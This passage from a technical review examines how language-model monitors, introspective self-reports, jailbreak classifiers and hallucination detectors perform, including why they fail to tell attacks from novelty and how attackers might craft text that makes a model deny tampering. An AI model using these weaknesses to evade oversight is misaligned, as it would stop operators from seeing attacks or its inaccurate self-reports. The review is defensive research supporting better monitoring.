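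An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identifies the concept correctly. If the order didn't matter, a model could pass by writing "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason and then inferring the injection from its own text. In one answer, the model did this, denying any injected thought until it had written the word.

Lindsey tested 50 words on several of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials.

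The low false-positive rate depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 answered yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection pointed to the right concept.

Opus 4.1 also reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials with strong random vectors, which represent no known concept. The words it gave for them followed no discernible pattern.

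### Detecting without naming

Lindsey's success rate counts only answers that both detect an injection and name the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately in two large open models, using 821 concepts.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Reported an injection, range over layers | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
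| Named the concept, range over layers | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The rates leave out incoherent answers. With so few control trials, Qwen's true false-positive rate could still be almost 10%.

When the models named the wrong concept, they often said "apple". It made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names (74.8%) and 21.3% of Llama's. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, which may explain why it says "apple" so often. Llama gives it 0.01%, so the frequency of "apple" among its wrong names remains unexplained. The other wrong names also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

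Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content, because the models' wrong guesses don't resemble the injected concept. The grading weakens this argument. It counted related words as correct, such as "cold" for "snow", so only unrelated guesses could be marked wrong. The low rate of correct naming under this lenient grading is better evidence for their conclusion. At the layer where each model reported the most injections, Llama named the concept or something close to it in about two-fifths of its reports, and Qwen in about a quarter at most.

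Other experiments changed detection and naming by different amounts. When the researchers changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to "Bread.", correct naming rose more than detection at every layer, by up to 17.7 percentage points for Qwen compared with 11.4 for detection. Stopping the injection before the answer began hardly affected Qwen's detection, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones could take about 43. This fits the idea that the vector keeps pushing the model to write about the concept until the word appears.

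*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states, also found that Llama detected injected states more readily than it identified them, in the one condition where it detected any.

Some of the apparent detection may just be a tendency to say yes. In one setting, Qwen claimed on 29% of injection trials that it could feel its hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model about as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on layers where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than it made these false claims. They also withdrew an earlier conclusion that the models have direct access to their own states, after finding that prompt length could explain much of the evidence. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a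 general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect.

### Evidence of richer information

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of more specific information in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the opening exchange and removed it before asking about it, so the model could draw only on the intermediate results it had stored for those earlier tokens. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of collecting written answers.

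With a plain question, the probability that the model reported an injection was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added text to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

In the identification test, the model received a numbered list of nine concepts, and the researchers measured the probability it gave each number. The score is mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Perfect identification would score log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and guessing would score 0. The added text raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. This is roughly the difference between narrowing nine equally likely candidates to six and narrowing them to four.

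The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The information was strongest shortly before the last layers and then weakened, so written answers would probably contain less of it.

Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can leave traces that the model doesn't recognize as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Such traces could be enough for a probe that reads the activations directly, but not for an operator who relies on the model's answer. Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification in this model (a correlation of 0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation.

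Gemma-3-27B provides stronger evidence that a model can sometimes name what it detects. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept both images and text. When shown a blank grey image, Gemma reported 44.7% of injections and named the concept in 34.7% of trials, with three false alarms in 972 control trials. When asked instead for the first word that came to mind, with the same injection, it gave the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% for the original question under the same strict scoring. The vector's general tendency to make the model say the word therefore can't explain most of the correct names.

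Qwen3-VL-8B reported even more injections, 61.3%, but named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials. That rate rose to 8.7% when it was asked for the first word that came to mind. Detection and naming are more closely linked in some models than in others.

### The circuit behind the default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma3-27B arrives at a yes or a no. They used transcoders, separately trained approximations of a layer's feed-forward block that break its computation into many small features. Two kinds of feature explain much of the behaviour:

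- Gate features, in the later layers, push the model towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection.
- Evidence carriers, concentrated just after the injected layer, respond when the activations shift in particular directions. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they suppress the gates.

An injection thus leads to a "yes" by switching off the default "no".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can lose the content. Suppose a gate's value is 10 minus the total evidence, and the model answers "no" if the value is above 5. Injecting "bread" adds 6 units of evidence through food-related features, and injecting "granite" adds 6 through geology-related features. In both cases, the gate falls to 4 and the model answers "yes". The two words activate different evidence carriers, but the gate combines their evidence into one number with a threshold, much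 like the monitors described earlier.

To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts and then reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested naming separately by starting the model's answer with a claim of detection, so the model only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates lowered correct naming less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Most of the information about the concept must therefore reach the answer by another route.

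In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a related division in three smaller models. The models had to report which of ten tokens, if any, had received an injection. Some attention heads, the "gate heads", influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it gave. Resetting the gate heads suppressed reports even when the router heads still supplied the location. The task tested where the change was rather than what it was, so the result supports the separation of detection from naming only indirectly.

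The circuit also makes a denial hard to interpret. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The unmodified model had evidently answered "no" in many cases where it could have detected the injection. Less training wouldn't solve this, since the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, reported injections on 42.3% of control trials and no more often on trials with an injection.

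### From injected concepts to real inputs

These experiments used injected vectors, and none measured how often a model would report attacks, nonsense, novelty or confabulation, or whether it could tell them apart. An injection makes the activations inconsistent with the text. A jailbreak, random typing and a question in Faroese are all text, and they produce the activations that such text normally produces. An invented birthday comes from the model's own computation. A mechanism that responds to a mismatch between text and activations might therefore miss all four.

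*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) comes closest to testing what text alone can do. It adds trials in which only the prompt pushed a concept, with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" it. When the choice was between an injection and no injection, Gemma-3-27B labelled 48.5% of these trials as injections, compared with 10.9% of real injections. Adding a third option, for manipulation through the prompt, didn't solve the problem. In one version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40.2% of real injections correctly and attributed 37.6% to the prompt.

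Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They point out that a rule that flags tampering whenever an activation norm crosses a threshold could also detect injections reliably. Like any other norm score, such a rule would have trouble identifying the cause.

Even ordinary input can lead to false reports. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that, with a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures although nothing had been injected. It named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. An operator who asked a model about injected thoughts when it received unfamiliar requests could get a confident and specific explanation for an anomaly that didn't exist.

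An attacker, who writes part of the prompt, could also exploit this sensitivity to wording, presumably by searching for text that makes a particular model deny that anything is wrong. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the added text helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

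## Using several signals or labelled examples

A monitor that compares one score with a threshold and a model that answers "yes" or "no" about its own state both leave out most of the detail in the model's activations. An operator can keep more of that detail by recording several signals for each message, measuring distance from known attacks as well as from normal use, or training a classifier on labelled examples.

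### Three signals for the five cases

Suppose an operator records the perplexity of each prompt, the distance of its activation from a mostly English reference set, and the semantic entropy of ten answers. The table shows how each signal would probably respond to the five example inputs. Entries marked "E" rest on evidence from similar inputs, and those marked "C" are conjecture.

| Input | Perplexity | Distance | Semantic entropy |
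|---|---|---|---|
| Request to make an email polite | Low (E) | Low (E) | Low to medium (C) |
| Garbled attack string | High (E) | High (C) | Low if the model always refuses or always complies (C) |
| Random typing | High if irregular (E) | High (C) | Low if the model asks what the user meant, high if it guesses (C) |
| Driving licence question in Faroese | High (E) | High (C) | Low if the model knows the procedure (C) |
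| Birthday of an obscure person | Low (C) | Low (C) | High (E) |

Nine of the 15 entries are conjecture. The distance column is especially uncertain because its only "E" follows from operators setting the threshold to let most ordinary requests through.

If the table is right, the pattern across the three signals picks out the invented birthday, the only case with normal input and varying answers. It doesn't separate the attack string, the random typing and the Faroese question from one another. Suppose the model always refuses the attack, asks the typist to try again and answers the Faroese question correctly. All three cases then have high perplexity, high distance and low entropy. The wording of the replies would tell them apart, but none of the three signals measures it.

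Different kinds of anomaly also call for different responses. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to out-of-distribution input by telling the user it can't produce an output. That would suit random typing, but it would needlessly turn away the Faroese speaker.

An input can also meet more than one of these conditions. A question in Faroese about an obscure person might score high on all three signals because it is both unfamiliar and likely to produce an invented answer. A fluent jailbreak, like the polite email, might score low on all three.

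Extra signals sometimes help. For example, adding prompt length improved Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity filter. But Li, Lu and colleagues found no clear advantage from adding a distance score to an uncertainty score on two of their three image collections, and Chauhan's three complementary families of scores all failed on unanswerable questions.

### One decision from several scores

An operator with several scores needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Raising one whenever any score crosses its own threshold increases false alarms. If four independent scores each flag 10% of normal inputs, about 34% of normal inputs will trigger at least one flag (1 − 0.9⁴).

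Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a rule that limits the total. It comes from earlier work on out-of-distribution detection and has four steps:

1. The operator collects *n* prompts that the model answers correctly and computes all *K* scores for each.
2. For a new prompt, the monitor converts each score into a p-value, *q* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*), where *m* is the number of collected prompts that score at least as high.
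3. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the *j*th one the threshold *t*ⱼ = (*j*/*K*) · *α* / [(1 + *ε*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)]. Here *α* is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept, and *ε* is a margin for the limited number of collected prompts.
4. It raises an alarm if any p-value is at or below its threshold.

For example, if nine of 999 collected prompts score as high as the new one, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. With four scores, an accepted rate of 10% and *ε* close to zero, the thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. A prompt with p-values of 0.01, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 sets off the alarm because one score is extreme. A prompt with p-values of 0.040, 0.045, 0.046 and 0.047 also sets it off, because all four scores are fairly high and the largest p-value is below 0.048.

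The operator receives the same alarm in both cases. It shows that at least one score looks abnormal, but not which one or why. The operator could keep the p-values and check which were small, but a p-value measures only how rare a score is among normal prompts, so it has the same limit as a density score.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the rule on wrong answers, using four scores that each measure disagreement among 20 sampled answers. The table gives the share of error-prone questions detected at a 10% false-alarm rate. CoQA contains questions about passages, asked as part of a conversation.

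| Questions and model | Worst single score | Best single score | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama-2-13B | 56.7% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 54.5% | 72.8% | 68.3% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 45.0% | 84.8% | 81.7% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
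| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 45.2% | 90.4% | 90.9% |

The best single score beat the combined rule in five of the eight rows, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which score that was. Lexical similarity, which compares the wording of the answers, was the best score for two models on CoQA and the worst for every model on TriviaQA. The combined rule was never more than 4.5 points behind the best score and always at least 13 points ahead of the worst, so it is useful for avoiding a bad choice of score.

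The test favoured scores based on disagreement among answers, because its normal group consisted of questions that the model answered consistently. A question counted as normal only if at least 18 of the 20 answers shared enough wording with the reference answer. A question that the model got right 15 times out of 20 counted as one that produces hallucinations.

The false-alarm limit is also less firm than the formula suggests. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration prompts are too few for a strong guarantee, and for these results they adjusted the thresholds by experiment to reach a 10% false-alarm rate. Like any limit set using normal examples, this one may not hold for unfamiliar input such as the Faroese question.

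### How much detectors overlap

Combining scores helps only if they carry different information. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared many detectors on the same task. Mechanistic anomaly detection means looking for signs that a model is producing its output through unusual internal processing, without assuming what might trigger this.

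They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested whether the detectors could separate hard questions with other Alice-like names from hard questions with Bob-like names.

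The normal test questions in this design were mildly novel, since they were harder than the reference questions and used new names. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have flagged both groups. Few other tests check whether a detector does this.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. On five kinds of arithmetic, the average across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other tasks, Llama's averages were between 0.42 and 0.53. For some of these, Llama had hardly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to behave differently on city population questions and sentiment judgments, where the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53.

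The detectors may also have responded partly to the names. In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every faulty one said "Bob". Adding more names made detection as hard or harder on every task but one. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer (0.828) than where it gave a wrong one (0.790), so an alarm did not indicate that the answer was wrong.

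Most of the activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a local-density score and at 0.99 with that of a count of internal features that never appeared in the reference set. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly draw the same distinctions, but the correlations show only that they do well on the same tasks and layers. They could still flag different inputs.

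Attribution detectors, which estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer, were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not, but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve results.

Giving a detector more data helped more. The best detector fitted only to normal examples averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Another detector also used the test questions, without labels showing which were faulty, and reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Unlabelled traffic can therefore supply some of the information about anomalies that normal examples lack, at least when the traffic contains many anomalies.

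### Two reference sets

An operator who has examples of attacks can use them as a second reference set. A contrastive score subtracts one distance from the other:

*c*(*x*) = *d*_normal(*x*) − *d*_attack(*x*).

The score is high for inputs closer to known attacks than to normal use. Suppose activations have two dimensions, normal use is centred on (0, 0), known attacks are centred on (4, 0), and both vary equally in every direction. The positions below are invented.

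| Input | Position | Distance from normal use | Distance from attacks | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 4.1 | −3.1 |
| Known kind of attack | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Question in Faroese | (0, 6) | 6.0 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| Random typing | (4, 6) | 7.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| New kind of attack | (−4, 0) | 4.0 | 8.0 | −4.0 |

A one-class detector would rate the Faroese question more suspicious than the known attack. With a threshold of 0, the contrastive score flags the attack and lets the question through. But it also flags the random typing as an attack, although the typing is far from both sets. It also rates the new kind of attack more normal than an ordinary request. An operator who kept both distances could at least see that the Faroese question and the random typing are unlike anything in either set.

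Hua and colleagues (2026) developed a detector of this kind, Representational Contrastive Scoring, to detect jailbreaks in models that accept both images and text. They had found that one-class detectors tend to reject unfamiliar kinds of benign input. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, their method measures an input's relative distance from benign and malicious examples at a single layer. It outperformed JailDAM, a one-class detector that learns to reconstruct benign inputs and flags inputs it reconstructs badly. The two methods differ in more than their use of malicious examples, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of adding them.

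The second set determines which condition the score can identify. *Revisiting JBShield* mentions another method, PALE, that applies a contrastive Mahalanobis score to hallucinations. To recognize both attacks and hallucinations, an operator would need examples of each and two separate scores.

### Kinds of attack left out of training

A probe, or any other classifier trained on labelled examples of ordinary use and all four conditions, could give each input five probabilities, one for each class, so an alarm would also indicate the most likely condition. But these probabilities must add up to 1 even when the input belongs to none of the five classes, so it matters how such classifiers handle kinds of input missing from their training.

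Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested this for attacks. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts using the text of the prompt, not the activations of the model under attack. For each of five types of jailbreak, they left all examples of that type out of training and then tested the classifier on them.

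| Type left out of training | AUROC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 0.99 | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 1.00 | 0% |
| "Sudo mode", which claims special access | 1.00 | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 0.99 | 4% |
| Moral arguments for breaking the rules | 0.99 | 8% |

The classifier did very well on types it had not seen, but those types may not have differed much from its training data. Three of them are similar, so when one was left out, the training data still included the other two. The moral arguments were the most distinct type, and the classifier missed more of them. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a jailbreak's strategy is, the less likely the classifier is to detect it.

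The boundaries between types were also uncertain. Most of the jailbreaks had no type label, so the researchers trained other classifiers to assign one, and these were more than 80% accurate for every type. Some examples of a type meant to be left out were probably still in the training data. The classifiers had only ten labelled moral arguments to train on.

The jailbreaks also shared much of their vocabulary, including words such as "openai", "guidelines" and "jailbreak". In an earlier test on known types, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.986, close to BERT's 0.997. A classifier that relies on such words might also flag a security trainer's question about how jailbreaks work. Hawkins and colleagues left out attacks made of random-looking characters and attacks in other languages, so the study did not test anything like the garbled string or the Faroese question.

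Results for classifiers that use activations are mixed. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, trained a detector on selected neurons of models that accept images and text. They report a high detection rate and few false alarms, even on attacks and benign data unlike the training data. This suggests that a detector can learn something general about attacks from labelled examples.

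*False Sense of Security* (2025) argues instead that probes for malicious input fail to generalize. Its materials include instructions for rewriting a text with different phrases and sentence structures while keeping its meaning. If a probe's classification changes after such a rewrite, the probe was responding to the form of the request. The same check would be useful for Gan and colleagues' detector, since a new attack can have the same form as old ones.

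### Wrong answers in another language

A detector of wrong answers faces a similar problem when the language or subject changes. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained small classifiers on token probabilities and on signals from inside six models, including how activations and attention change between layers. The questions came from the English TruthfulQA, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic collection. GPT-4o labelled the models' answers as right or wrong.

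The table shows AUROCs on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA for classifiers with different training data.

| Model | Trained on the Arabic version | Trained on the English version | Trained on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
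| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training SILMA's detector in English instead of Arabic took it from good to worse than chance, but the same change made no difference for Phi-4-mini. A classifier can also transfer well in one direction and poorly in the other. Aya's classifier lost little when it moved from English to Arabic, but on English questions its AUROC was 0.83 after English training and 0.57 after Arabic training.

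Alansari and colleagues attribute the better transfer in some models to internal representations that English and Arabic share. The models gave lower and more widely spread token probabilities in Arabic, so the researchers had to correct for this by rescaling the signals separately for each language, using the whole test set. A monitor that receives a single question in Faroese has no such set, and might flag a correct answer as wrong because of the language.

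Training on a different dataset sometimes appeared to help. On HalluScore, the AUROC of Phi-4-mini's classifier rose from 0.57 to 0.72 when Alansari and colleagues trained it on the Arabic TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore. They suggest that TruthfulQA provides cleaner examples. But the test set was very unbalanced. The classifier trained on HalluScore had an F1 score of 97.77% in every run, which is exactly what flagging all 206 answers would give if 197 of them were wrong. An AUROC based on only nine correct answers is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

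The study measures wrong answers in general, including popular misconceptions, so a classifier trained to find invented birthdays might transfer better or worse.

### What hidden states add to the output

A classifier can also learn from labels how to weigh many signals at once. Li, Ma and Wang first trained one on the prompt, the answer's text, format and token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden activations then raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 and 0.039.

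In the open-ended task, a model read a description of a cyberattack technique or a software weakness and had to give its identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, an error similar to making up someone's birthday. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Output and prompt | Activations alone | All together |
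|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Llama often explained its multiple-choice answers. Including the full explanations in the output signals raised the result without activations from 0.747 to 0.769, which cut the gain from adding activations to 0.039, down from 0.060. Leaving the explanations out would have overstated the value of the activations.

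The gain on identifiers was tiny for a different reason. For Qwen, knowing only which identifier the model had written already gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. The same invented identifiers could occur in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could partly learn a list of known inventions. Li, Ma and Wang note that they can't tell from their data how well the method would work on identifiers it hasn't seen. For Llama, activations closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on identifiers and 17% on multiple choice, so their relative contribution was similar on both tasks.

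An operator who already has labels and good output signals can therefore expect activations to help modestly in finding wrong answers. The study gives little evidence about whether activations would help distinguish an attack from a novel request, because all its inputs were legitimate questions.

### Tests on several conditions

No published study appears to have measured how well a single monitor tells attacks, nonsense, novelty and confabulation apart. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) applies one method to several kinds of misbehaviour and notes that existing detectors typically focus on specific scenarios.

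The closest studies cover several conditions one at a time. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) tests a method that uses hidden activations to detect jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors (hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model), with separate data for each. *SoK* (2025) covers the same three conditions and fairness, with a separate mixture of benign and problematic prompts for each. *Revisiting JBShield* describes two more examples. In MAAD, a benchmark with seven kinds of failure, the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall. Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers and detected both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs well.

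A monitor may detect each condition separately without being able to distinguish between them. Suppose scores are distributed as N(0,1) for normal inputs and as N(3,1) for each of the four conditions. The AUROC is then 0.98 for each condition against normal inputs, but 0.5 for any one condition against another.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a backdoor detector, with the same threshold, on three kinds of jailbreak against a model without a backdoor. As a control, it also ran 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak technique, to see whether the detector responded to the framing or to the harmful content. In three of the backdoor tests, on Qwen2.5-7B, the detector reduced the attacks' success rate to 1% or less but flagged 15.5% to 20% of clean inputs. Running the opposite control, harmless requests in a jailbreak's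 wording, would help show whether an alarm indicates harm.

A direct test would use labelled examples of all four conditions and of ordinary requests, and report how often the monitor mistakes each kind for each of the others. Some prompts would need to match in length and language, including jailbreaks, ordinary questions and questions about obscure people, all in Faroese. Otherwise, a monitor could do well just by classifying long prompts as attacks and foreign-language prompts as novel.

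## What a merged alarm costs in false alarms and missed harms

An operator has to act on an alarm, and each of the four conditions calls for a different response. If the alarm doesn't identify the condition, every flagged message gets the same response. The table below shows what happens when that response doesn't fit the condition.

### Four responses to one alarm

| Cause of the alarm | Refuse or escalate | Ask to rephrase | Answer, then add to the reference set | Check the answer or abstain |
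|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Correct | The attacker gets another try | The model may comply, and the monitor learns that the attack is normal | A fact-checker may approve a harmful answer because it is accurate |
| Nonsense | The sender looks like a suspect | Correct | The model guesses at a meaning, and noise enters the reference set | The check is wasted |
| Novelty | A legitimate user gets no help | The user rewords a question that was already clear | Correct | The user waits, and may lose a correct answer |
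| Confabulation | The user gets no answer and no reason | The model may invent another answer | The user receives the invented answer | Correct |
| Ordinary request | A legitimate user gets no help | The user is delayed | Little harm | The user is delayed |

Asking the user to rephrase is the least harmful mistake in most rows, but it does little against a determined attacker or a confabulation such as an invented birthday. Adding a flagged input to the reference set is the most dangerous mistake if the input is an attack, because a distance score will then treat similar attacks as normal. Refusal stops the attack, but its value depends on how many other people it turns away.

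### A million requests

Suppose the monitor from the earlier example with five score distributions receives a million requests and flags everything that scores above 2. The mix of traffic is invented, like the scores.

| Condition | Requests | Share flagged | Alarms | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 949,000 | 2.3% | 21,590 | 927,410 |
| Novelty | 30,000 | 50.0% | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Confabulation | 10,000 | 15.9% | 1,590 | 8,410 |
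| Nonsense | 10,000 | 97.7% | 9,770 | 230 |
| Attack | 1,000 | 50.0% | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4.8% | 48,450 | 951,550 |

Only 1.0% of the alarms are attacks. An operator who refused every flagged message would turn away about 96 non-attacks for each attack stopped, and would still miss 500 attacks. The monitor rarely flags ordinary requests, but there are so many of them that they make up the largest group of alarms. At two minutes per alarm, human review would take about 1,600 hours.

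A stricter threshold shortens the queue but misses more harm:

| Threshold | Alarms | Attacks among them | Attacks missed | Confabulations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191,370 | 579 (0.3%) | 421 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 48,450 | 500 (1.0%) | 500 | 8,410 |
| 3 | 15,100 | 421 (2.8%) | 579 | 9,770 |
| 4 | 5,980 | 250 (4.2%) | 750 | 9,990 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes more than two-thirds of the alarms but misses 79 more attacks. This avoids about 420 false alarms for each extra attack missed, so the higher threshold is better only if a missed attack is less than 420 times as bad as a false alarm. This comparison doesn't include the roughly 1,360 additional invented answers that the higher threshold also misses.

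Attacks make up at most 4.8% of the alarms at any threshold, because the garbled attacks have the same scores as nonsense and there are 500 of them, compared with 10,000 nonsense messages.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met this problem earlier, in systems that monitor computers and networks for break-ins. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the limiting factor for such a system is its false-alarm rate. The paper illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among 10,000 people, the test will find the one who is ill and wrongly flag about 100 who are healthy, so a positive result means only a 1% chance of disease.

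The general rule is

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

In the invented traffic, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. The monitor flags 50% of attacks and 4.8% of everything else, so an alarm multiplies those odds by 10.4, and the same 1.0% of alarms are attacks. For half of the alarms to be attacks, the multiplier would have to be 999. Detecting every attack would only double the current multiplier, so most of the improvement has to come from lowering the false-alarm rate. Even with perfect detection, that rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

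Too many false alarms can also cause missed attacks. People may disable or ignore a system that often raises false alarms, according to the UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection*.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions despite extensive research on it. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. Lecture slides from UC Riverside list the obstacles they identified, including the high cost of errors, the enormous variability of the input, and a "semantic gap between results and their operational interpretation". An anomaly detector can flag unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack or something harmless, such as new software or a misconfigured machine.

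A Stanford course outline summarizes their advice as narrowing the system's scope, preferring classification to outlier detection, and giving the analyst context for each alert. The safeguards that AI laboratories now describe mostly follow the first two recommendations. They are classifiers trained on labelled examples of a few kinds of harm, and they have much lower false-alarm rates than the hypothetical monitor, but new attacks can make their labels out of date.

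### Jailbreak detection over ten months

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. They reconstructed most of the jailbreaks by taking 76 templates from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, sampling them according to their popularity on each day, and inserting harmful questions.

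A classifier trained on the first month of data and left unchanged caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign prompts. In a separate measurement over 28-day windows, the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

On the invented million requests, the 95.8% detection rate would produce 958 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about half of the alarms would be attacks. Allowing false alarms on 1% of non-attack requests would raise detection to 98.0%, but only 9% of the alarms would then be attacks. If just one request in 10,000 were an attack, about 9% of the alarms would be attacks even at the stricter setting. In the dataset, one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so the alarms there look far more reliable than they would in most real traffic.

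Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own labels. This raised detection to 99.7% at the same false-alarm rate, as good as having people label every prompt. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could no longer reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained on human labels. A detector that labels a new attack as benign is then retrained on that error, much like a monitor that adds attacks to its reference set.

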